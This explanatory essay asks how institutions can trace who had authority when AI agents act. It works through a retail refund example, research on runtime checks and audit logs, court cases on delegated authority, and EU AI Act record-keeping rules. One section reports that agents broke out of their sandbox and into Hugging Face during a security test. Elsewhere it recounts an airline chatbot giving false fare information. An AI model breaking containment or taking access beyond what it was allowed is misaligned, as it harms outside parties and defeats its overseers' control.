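# Accountability continuity: tracing who had authority to decide when AI agents act

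## What does it mean to trace authority rather than outcomes?

An institution and its computer systems have accountability continuity if someone reviewing a decision later, such as a judge, regulator, auditor or manager, can establish who had authority for it and whether the conditions on that authority were met at the time. This is hardest when an AI agent made the decision or carried it out. The outcome, such as a refund, a refused claim or a changed setting, is usually easy to see, but the authority behind it can be hard to trace a week later.

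"Accountability continuity" is not a settled term. The nearest wording is "continuity of authority", from Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that works on digital identity. They use it to mean that an action stays connected to the source of the right to take it, however many people and systems are in between.

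### Authority, conditions and the forum

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, moving money or changing files, rather than only producing text. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a language model to a copilot, which produces content on request, and an agent to an autopilot, which takes an open-ended goal, plans the steps and carries them out with limited supervision. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

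Authority is the right, given by law or by an organisation, to make a certain kind of decision, which is different from the technical ability to act. A payroll clerk whose login opens every salary record still has no right to raise their own pay. Rules and professional norms keep most people within their authority. Bucci and Lu point out that software needs explicit controls instead, and that without them a system acts to the limit of what it can do.

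To delegate is to pass some authority to another party, either a person or an agent. An agent has no authority of its own, so its authority to do anything traces back to someone who held that authority and delegated part of it. Delegated authority usually comes with conditions that must be met for it to be used validly, such as a spending limit, a prior review or an unexpired mandate. If those conditions aren't met, the delegate has no authority to act, even if it is still technically able to.

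Real mandates are often vaguer than this. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to approach and what kinds of deal to make. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, the agent should interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Some questions about authority will therefore stay arguable even with a perfect record.

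*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between two parties, the actor and the forum. The actor has to give reasons for what they did and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. A forum may be a court, a regulator, an audit office, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a superior in the same organisation. Different forums apply different standards, so the same conduct can satisfy one and fail another. Bovens also insists that openness alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

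The actor in this relationship is a person or an organisation. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) likewise says that people and organisations answer for the machines under their control. A forum that looks into an agent's action therefore needs to find the person or organisation behind the agent and establish exactly what they had allowed.

### One refund and four histories

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to settle complaints. The head of customer service, who has the right to grant refunds, has given it a mandate to pay up to £500 without asking anyone, provided no fraud review is open on the customer's account. At 11.20 on a Tuesday, the agent pays £420 to a customer whose order arrived smashed. The customer deserved the money and the amount was right. That payment could have come about in at least four ways.

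| What lay behind the £420 | Did the agent have authority? | What a later reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The limit was £500, no review was open and the mandate stood | Yes | That the payment was authorised, if the records cover all three conditions |
| A fraud analyst had opened a review of the account at 10.50 | No | That the payment was unauthorised, if the records include the review and its time |
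| The head of customer service had revoked the mandate at 9.00 | No | That the payment was unauthorised, if the records include the revocation |
| The retailer had used limits of £300 and £500 that month, and the log does not show which was in force | It depends on the limit | Neither |

In the case of the open review, the analyst finds nothing wrong and closes it two days later, so the customer loses nothing and the retailer has paid what it owed. But at 11.20 the agent had no authority to make that decision. Managers may well approve the refund afterwards, but that would be a new decision, made later by different people. This matters because the next customer may be a fraudster, and the same fault would lead the agent to pay them just as promptly. An audit that sampled refunds and checked only whether customers deserved them would count this one as a success.

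In the case of the revoked mandate, the agent could still make the payment but no longer had the authority to. The payment system accepted its credential more than two hours after the head of customer service had withdrawn permission. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution gap, meaning that an approval that was valid when issued may no longer cover the action when it happens. They built a control layer that checks again just before an action goes out, and ran it on 42 scripted cases. It identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The system they compared it with was designed never to revisit an approval, so the result shows that a second check can catch stale approvals but not how common they are in real firms. A few cases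 will remain under any design. Bucci and Lu note that a revocation and an action can occur at the same instant, and they want institutions to decide beforehand what happens then.

The missing limit is a different problem. The payment was either within the limit or over it, but the reader can't tell which. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts when an auditor tests a rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the recorded steps relevant to the rule contains that field, the auditor can't determine whether the system complied, however many events it logged. Ten thousand lines about the call to the payment service would not help a reader who needs to know whether the limit that morning was £300 or £500.

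Accountability continuity is therefore different from good behaviour. In the cases of the open review and the revoked mandate, the agent acted without authority, but the retailer still has accountability continuity if a reader can find that out from its records. If the limit is missing from the records, the retailer lacks accountability continuity, even if the limit was £500 all along and nothing went wrong.

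In the reverse case, the payment is authorised but the result is bad. A different customer broke the vase at home and sent a convincing photograph, and the agent paid £480. The agent had authority to pay because the limit was £500, the mandate was still in force and no review was open. Bucci and Lu make the general point that a system can stay within its scope and still produce bad results if somebody drew the scope badly. Here, the person to question is the head of customer service, who set the limit and did not ask for the broken goods back. In the case of the revoked mandate, it would be whoever was supposed to switch off the credential.

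Some experimental evidence supports treating authority and outcome separately. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) compared pairs of workflows that reached the same result, one direct and the other tied to a layer that records which authority and which facts governed each step. One test used five scenarios and 13 invented institutional documents, including drafts and expired waivers as decoys. Both workflows chose every expected action, but they differed in whether they cited documents with no authority over the matter. In another test, which involved taking on a new supplier, one of six claims of completed work lacked the evidence that the rules required. The direct workflow closed the job anyway, while the other kept it open.

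Salas wrote the test cases, so they establish that such pairs can occur but reveal little about how often. Writing down the conditions for authority so that a machine can apply them is also harder than agreeing that authority matters. Salas wrote a rule to block a decision when the papers lacked a required kind of authority, but on synthetic cases from outside the setting it was designed for, the rule blocked every complete file along with the incomplete ones.

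### Explanation, logging and liability

Explainability concerns why a model produced an output. Even a flawless account of why the model produced £420, covering the photograph, the price of the item and the customer's past orders, could be identical in all four histories, because it leaves out the revocation, the open review and the limit in force. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue more broadly that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions of the people who set it up, which an explanation of the model doesn't cover. Rule and authority belong to what Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls justifications, which give reasons for accepting a decision, as distinct from explanations, which describe how it came about.

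An ordinary log is a time-ordered record of what happened that a system writes while it runs. The retailer's log may have the payment at 11.20 correct to the millisecond. Building on Bovens, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) treats a log as possible evidence in an accountability procedure, not as the procedure itself. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which parts of that procedure an outsider could identify. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, a point at which a person or a policy could stop an action in 6, and a way for someone to challenge the action in 1. The imbalance is large, although they picked sources rich in technical detail and could see only what was public, so firms may have controls that the count misses.

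Law and contract can often settle liability, the question of who pays, without establishing who decided anything. Bovens describes how courts and regulators commonly hold the organisation to account and so avoid working out which official did what. Contracts can have a similar effect. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of the terms of service that govern coding agents, found that the terms treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent and make the user responsible, however much the agent did on its own. The retailer might have to bear the loss from a bad refund under all four histories. If so, establishing liability would not help it decide whether to repair the fraud check, the revocation process or the log.

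Who had authority bears on who is liable when several parties share the work and dispute the loss. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that traces cannot support an assessment of liability unless they show who controlled a given part of a workflow, what evidence was available and when someone could have stepped in.

### Reviewability, decision provenance and traceability

Accountability continuity draws on three older ideas. The first is reviewability, proposed by Cobbe and colleagues, under which an organisation keeps the records needed to review an automated decision and the whole process around it, from commissioning the system through model building and everyday use to later investigation. They took the idea from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally asks whether the body reached it properly, not whether the result was right. Under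 one long-standing principle, a nominated decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. The refund case closely resembles this, and reviewability would extend the search back beyond 11.20 on Tuesday, to the papers in which the retailer decided to let an agent pay refunds at all.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record information that is relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read it. They don't want everything recorded, because too much information can hide a process just as missing information can. They leave the format of the records open.

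Decision provenance follows the data. Singh and colleagues use the term for records that show the chain of inputs that led to a decision and the effects that followed, across all the systems and organisations involved. In the open review, these records would show whether the fraud team's flag reached the agent before 11.20, and so whether the agent disregarded the flag or never received it, which matters a good deal to whoever has to fix the fault. But data and authority can take different routes. For example, a flag may arrive on time and intact even though the colleague who set it had no right to do so.

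Traceability is the broadest of the three. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people built it and for what purpose, and to connect those records to governance goals. Technical standards use the word more narrowly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a joint standard of ISO, IEC and IEEE that defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between things such as a requirement and a system element. It also quotes a design principle from NIST, the American standards agency, under which one can trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf the system takes it. NIST's version is close to the present subject because it identifies the principal, but it does not distinguish between the four histories, since the agent acted on behalf of the retailer in all of them and only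 the conditions differed.

### What agents change

A human clerk could also have paid the £420 under a mandate that had lapsed that morning, but organisations that rely on people tend to make it possible to check who made a decision. According to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge them and committees approve them, so one can ask who approved any large trade and why. Agents disrupt this arrangement in several ways, most obviously through their speed. Kolt doubts that the usual monitoring methods will work on agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. If the retailer's agent pays 1,000 refunds an hour and a revocation takes twenty minutes to reach the payment system, more than 300 unauthorised payments go out in the meantime. Most of those customers may well have been owed the money, in which case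 they would have no reason to complain.

Agents also divide the work among themselves. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrating agent that splits a goal into parts and gives them to specialised agents, some of which pass their parts on again. The decision then consists of many connected smaller decisions, and there is no single moment when anyone made it. In the retailer's case, one agent might read the complaint, another check for fraud reviews and a third pay. If a review opened after the second agent checked at 10.45 and before the third paid at 11.20, each agent did its job correctly, but the payment was made while a review was open. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore calls for a trace that runs from the principal who started the work to every later access and includes the authorisation that applied at that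 moment, which is much more than a list of calls provides.

The last difference is whose name appears in the log. Many agents act under a person's credentials, for good reasons. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, gives its agent the user's identity so that a shared facility can attribute each job to a known person and limit the agent to that person's privileges. It adds separate controls over actions that change anything, because the agent can start things the user never individually specified. Without a record from controls like these, the name shows whose privileges the agent used but not who made the decision. If the refund agent works through a team leader's login, the entry for 11.20 bears her name whether or not she approved the refund.

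## When does a court need to know who decided?

The name on a document may not show who made the decision, a problem courts faced long before AI agents began working through other people's logins. Courts can often settle who pays without finding out who decided. But some cases depend on who held a power on a particular day, and a gap in the evidence can then undo a conviction or the sale of a house.

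### When the wrong person decides

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams* (2020) concerned a detention order from July 1973. The British government was then detaining suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland without trial. Under a 1972 Order, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland could make an interim custody order against a suspect. A Minister of State, one rank below, signed the order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape from the Maze prison on Christmas Eve 1973 and again the following July, and courts convicted him of both attempts in 1975. The offence was attempting to escape from lawful custody, so both convictions depended on the order being valid.

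Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona* (2020) recounts how Adams learned from government files released under the thirty-year rule that there had been doubts at the time about whether his detention was lawful. The files included a July 1974 legal opinion by Brian Hutton, a barrister advising the government, who thought a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered the case personally. The prosecutions went ahead even though, according to a Downing Street note from the same month, an examination of Adams's papers had shown that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State in 1973, had not considered it personally.

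The government's defence was the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case. When Parliament gives a power to a minister, officials in the department may generally use it in the minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what those officials do. So for most decisions, a court has no reason to ask whether the minister saw the papers. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal applied the principle in 2018 and upheld the convictions.

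The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The 1972 Order gave the Secretary of State the power to make an order, and a separate paragraph allowed junior ministers to sign one. Separating the two would have had little point if whoever signed could also decide. The judges also gave weight to how serious detention without trial is, and they saw no evidence that considering each case personally would have overburdened the Secretary of State. They quashed the convictions 45 years after the trials.

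The court had less evidence for this than the result suggests. All the parties accepted that a junior minister had made the decision, and the court proceeded on that assumption. Policy Exchange's *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020) points out that the judgment never identifies the Minister of State who signed, and records only a lack of evidence that Whitelaw had considered the case. A dated note of whether Whitelaw had read the file would have settled the question in 1975.

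Parliament has since tried to reverse the effect of the ruling. The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 treats custody orders made by junior ministers as always having been valid, and bars compensation claims based on their invalidity. In 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared parts of those provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a declaration leaves an Act in force but puts pressure on Parliament to change it. The new Labour government promised to replace the Act while looking for another way to prevent payouts. In October 2025 it introduced a bill meant partly to confirm that junior ministers could make the orders.

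### When nobody can prove the power

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *U.S. Bank Nat. Ass'n v. Ibanez* (2011) arose from two home loans in Springfield, one to Antonio Ibanez and the other to Mark and Tammy LaRace. Nobody disputed that the borrowers had stopped paying. U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo foreclosed, published the required notices and bought the houses themselves at auction in July 2007. Massachusetts lets a lender foreclose without going to court, but only the holder of the mortgage has the power to sell. When the banks later asked a court to confirm that they owned the houses, they relied on written assignments of the mortgages that were dated ten and fourteen months after the auctions.

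The banks then argued that they had received the mortgages earlier, in the deals by which Wall Street firms pooled thousands of loans and sold shares in the pool to investors. The court said a signed agreement with a schedule that clearly identified the loan could be enough to prove this, even if nobody had recorded the transfer in the public land register, as long as the party transferring the mortgage held it. But U.S. Bank produced only an offering document that described a future transfer, and no schedule listing the Ibanez loan. Wells Fargo had an agreement but could not show that the company transferring the LaRace mortgage had ever owned it. Wells Fargo's later assignment carried an effective date before the auction, but the court did not accept that date as a substitute for an actual transfer, because a later document can only confirm a transfer that took place.

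Both sales were void. One of the judges, Robert Cordy, agreed with the result and remarked on the banks' "utter carelessness" in documenting what they owned.

The banks may have held one or both mortgages in July 2007. An auditor who can't tell from the surviving records can report that the question is undecidable, but a court usually has to find for one side, so it asks who had to prove the point. Here, the party claiming the power had to prove it. The refund with the missing limit would come out the same way if the retailer had to prove that the payment was authorised, and the opposite way if someone else had to prove that it was not.

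The damage also reached people who had done nothing wrong. Singer's *Massachusetts high court voids title when a buyer purchases property* describes how the same court ruled later in 2011, in Bevilacqua v. Rodriguez, that a lender who had not foreclosed properly could not pass good title to a later buyer. As in the Adams case, the legislature eventually stepped in, and a 2015 Massachusetts law generally gives former owners three years to challenge such a foreclosure, after which the title is safe.

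### When there may have been no decision

Somebody had clearly made a decision in the Adams and Ibanez cases, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the possibility that nobody had. A taxpayer who owed income tax and a large amount of interest had asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest.

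An officer had entered some details into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template. He did not read it before it went out, and he had not decided to waive anything. Two of the three judges held that a legal decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the expression, but nobody had gone through the mental process, so there was no decision and the taxpayer could not hold the tax office to the letter's terms.

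Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies work, now that some or all of the process can happen without human thought. In his view, an agency that sends a letter of this kind in the ordinary course of business has made a decision, whatever the officer had in mind.

Both positions have drawbacks. The majority protected public revenue from a clerical error, but disadvantaged someone who had no way of knowing what went on inside the tax office. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, uses the case to ask whether traditional administrative law still suits the digital age. Much of Australian judicial review applies to "decisions". If a machine refuses someone a benefit and no official has thought about it, the majority's test could leave that person with nothing to challenge.

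In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). Some Australian statutes, including those on social security and migration, avoid the difficulty by treating the output of an approved computer program as the decision of a named official. This settles whose decision it is in law, but the official may never have heard of the case.

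### Reasons given at the time

American courts apply a related rule to the reasons for a decision. In SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1943), a utility company's managers had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, based on its reading of earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The SEC's lawyers defended the order by citing the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not uphold it on a ground that the SEC had not used when it made the order.

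The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Both orders went against the managers, but only the second was lawful, because the agency had given a different basis for it.

The most prominent recent use of the rule is Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020). In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the country illegally as children, citing the Attorney General's conclusion that it was unlawful. A lower court found this explanation inadequate and gave the department time to provide a better one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then left the decision in place and wrote a memorandum giving further reasons for it.

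The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider the new reasons in Nielsen's memorandum. The department could defend Duke's decision on Duke's reasons or make a new decision with new reasons, and it had chosen to defend the old one. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Attorney General's view of the law bound Duke. But the Attorney General had objected mainly to the benefits that came with the programme, such as work permits, so Duke still had discretion over whether to keep the protection from deportation without them. She had not considered doing so.

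In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule exists to stop lawyers inventing reasons in court, and that a memorandum from Nielsen, the head of the department, is different. That is a fair objection to how far the majority took the rule, since Nielsen had the authority to decide the matter. But she had not made the decision under review. If later officials could add reasons to it, a court could be reviewing a decision that nobody had made in that form.

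The same reasoning would apply if a public body let an AI agent refuse a licence and asked the model a month later why. The model would produce a new explanation, which might be accurate, but a court applying Chenery would want to know what the public body had relied on at the time.

Courts usually do not try to reconstruct an official's thinking, however. In a 1936 case about livestock market fees, the US Supreme Court said that whoever decides a case must hear it, meaning that an official must consider the evidence before deciding. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision and how much he had consulted his staff. Unless there is strong evidence of bad faith, American courts generally presume that officials did their jobs properly and look only at the written record.

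### Why courts can often do without tracing

In most lawsuits about money, the court doesn't need to know who had authority to decide. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault and had forbidden the conduct. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a rival's bus, which overturned. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver was doing the company's work, even though he did it badly.

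The claimant may not even have to say which employee was at fault. In Cassidy v Ministry of Health (1951), an operation on two stiff fingers left a man with a useless hand. The English Court of Appeal found the hospital authority liable without making him show whether the surgeon, another doctor or a nurse had been careless. The authority employed all of them, so his claim didn't depend on which one was at fault.

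Under the contract law doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound by the acts of someone who lacked actual authority if the principal's own words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that person had it. In Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties (1964), a director of a property company hired architects. The board had never appointed him managing director but had let him act as one, so the company had to pay the architects' bill. An outsider in the architects' position does not have to ask for the board minutes. The doctrine does not protect an outsider who knew or should have realised that the authority was missing.

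Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) is the best-known example involving a machine. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The correct rule, on another page of the same website, was that the airline gave no discount after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers.

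The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims online, rejected Air Canada's argument, calling it remarkable because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal person. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. The tribunal reached its decision without any information from the airline about how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a program that only gave information, but its reasoning would easily apply to an agent that promised a customer a refund.

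If the retailer's agent tells a customer that it has approved the £420 refund, and the customer has no reason to doubt it, a court could well hold the retailer to that message under any of the four histories. The retailer's records of its limits, reviews and revocations would make little difference to that customer's claim. Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by a person, so strictly it does not apply to an AI agent's actions, but a court can hold the company liable on other grounds, including its own carelessness in setting up or supervising the software.

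The objection to tracing is therefore right for the typical claim by an outsider against a single company. Courts would even harm claimants by requiring proof of who decided, because the company nearly always holds that evidence. Any legal need for accountability continuity has to come from other kinds of case.

### Public powers, personal fault and shared losses

The usual reply is that tracing still matters where a public body has limited powers, where a court must find a particular person at fault, and where several parties have to share a loss. Each point is correct, but applies more narrowly than it may seem.

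A company can choose to be bound by an unauthorised act, and apparent authority sometimes binds it even when it doesn't. A public body generally can't acquire a power that Parliament withheld, even if it appears to have it, which is why Adams's convictions could be quashed after 45 years. But the Carltona principle means English courts seldom need to know who in a department decided. And since 2015, in most judicial reviews, they have had to refuse a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one.

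Sometimes a lack of authority makes an act unlawful but has little effect on the damages owed. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had unlawfully detained Walumba Lumba, a foreign prisoner, after his sentence ended, because officials had applied a secret policy that contradicted the published one. It awarded him only £1 because the department would have detained him under the published policy too.

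Personal fault is a stronger reason to ask who decided, because no court can send an organisation to prison or strike it off a professional register. A professional tribunal may need to know, for example, whether a doctor who signed insurance denials in bulk decided any of them. Even a company's own guilt can depend on which person was at fault. In Tesco v Nattrass (1972), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the cheap packets had run out. Tesco argued that it had taken proper care and that the store manager was at fault. The House of Lords accepted this defence because a branch manager was too junior to count as the company itself. For fraud and other economic crimes, a 2023 UK law now makes a company guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. This makes companies easier to convict, but prosecutors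 still need to identify a manager and establish what that manager had authority to do.

The last ground will probably matter most to businesses using agents. A company that has paid an outsider may want to recover the money from someone else. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English court divides a loss between the parties liable for it according to what is just and equitable, given how far each was responsible for the damage. Actual authority also matters again here. The director in Freeman & Lockyer could bind his company to the architects without permission, but the company could still have complained to him about it. A person who claims authority they don't have must also compensate whoever relied on the claim, under a rule dating from Collen v Wright (1857).

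Suppose the retailer bought its refund agent from one supplier and its fraud checks from another, and thousands of bad refunds went out over a weekend. The retailer bears the loss at first. Whether it can recover any of the money depends on whether the fraud flags arrived, whether the agent ignored them, and who last changed the refund limit. If the suppliers' contracts cap or exclude liability, the answers will help little in court, and if the loss is small, the parties will probably settle without them. Tracing is most useful when the loss is large and the contracts leave liability open, but a firm can't know in advance which disputes those will be.

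### Whose permission does a shopping agent need?

AI agents add a difficulty when they work on somebody else's website, because more than one party can claim the right to allow or forbid what they do. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this in its store, and told it again afterward. Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being, although she had indicated that the case was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

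The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote the ruling for the three judges. The Act punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges thought Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so they did not decide whether the customer's permission was enough to authorise access.

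They reached this conclusion by tracing the data. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays on the user's machine, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The word "whoever" refers to a person, and the assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. Smith added that any ambiguity in a criminal statute should count against liability, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

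In the earlier case of Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), however, the same appeals court found a company liable for continuing to act on Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. The judges in 2026 distinguished that case because the 2016 court had simply assumed that the company was the one accessing Facebook. If another court finds that an agent's maker does access the platform, Power Ventures suggests that the user's consent alone will not protect the maker.

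Smith deliberately kept the ruling narrow. It sets up no general regime for AI agents, leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and does not stop Amazon from controlling its store through the terms its customers accept. It also does not cover a case in which other evidence shows that Perplexity controlled the assistant enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and said that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

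Amazon has since pursued both openings. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. No court has ruled on the accusation. Server records could change the answer to who accessed Amazon, because the August decision rested on an account of which computer communicated with which.

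Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that an unauthorised agent breaches conditions that customers have accepted. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Perplexity had likewise decided against using the short label that a browser could send to a website to show that an agent was at work. Without such a label, a platform may find it hard to distinguish a customer's own clicks from an agent's, and so to show which visits broke its terms. A customer who wants to dispute an order they never meant to place may also find it hard to show that the agent placed it.

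### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Nobody claims that a user gave permission.

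Under this theory, a court can largely avoid asking who authorised the attack. The state does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to break in, or that the agents went beyond a mandate. If the harm was foreseeable and the precautions were poor, the company could be liable even if every employee would have forbidden the attack. The London bus company was held liable even though it had forbidden its driver's conduct.

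Authority still matters for the earlier decisions about safeguards, since someone chose the test environment and someone judged it secure enough. A finding against the company may not require their names, just as the hospital's patient did not need the name of the careless member of staff. But what those people knew when they decided bears directly on whether the attack was foreseeable, and records from before the break-in will be better evidence of what they knew than explanations written afterwards. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a separate demand by 15 states for transparency about the same incident. California's own law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, so the state may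 have to get much of its evidence through the lawsuit.

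## What must firms already record for regulators about who decided?

Regulators can make firms create evidence before any harm occurs, whereas a litigant has to gather it afterwards, often from an opponent who holds most of it. Several European and British rules already require such records, but most of the records show only what a system did. A few identify the person or program responsible, and fewer still show that that person or program had the right to act.

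### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies most of its record-keeping duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and identifying people at a distance by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as lifts and toys, that are covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The retailer's refund agent would normally belong to neither group, but an agent that turns down job applicants would be high-risk.

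Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the provider (usually the system's developer) and the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor how the system works in practice.

Suppose a recruitment agency's agent rejects an applicant. The agency's policy lets the agent reject people who lack relevant experience, but a recruiter must decide if the applicant has asked for a disability adjustment. A log designed for Article 12 might contain the application, the agent's score and the time. The article doesn't expressly require an entry for the policy, the manager who approved it or the check for an adjustment request. The agency would be wise to record all three, but could probably comply without doing so.

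Article 12 requires more detailed logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A log that names two verifiers is better evidence than most, but it doesn't show that either person was entitled to confirm the match. An investigator would also need their training files and the documents appointing them.

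Other high-risk systems need human overseers too. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority here means the power to intervene in the system, so a technician at the recruitment agency might be able to stop the agent without having any right to hire or reject anyone. Neither article expressly requires a record of what the overseer did in each case. Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

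Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. People can ask the deployer for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. (Online platforms owe their users a comparable statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act.) The rejected applicant might learn that the agent ranked her and that her lack of experience was decisive, but not who had allowed the agent to reject applicants.

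The duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under section A of Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules generally do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply unless its design later changes significantly.

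### How finance identifies the decision-maker

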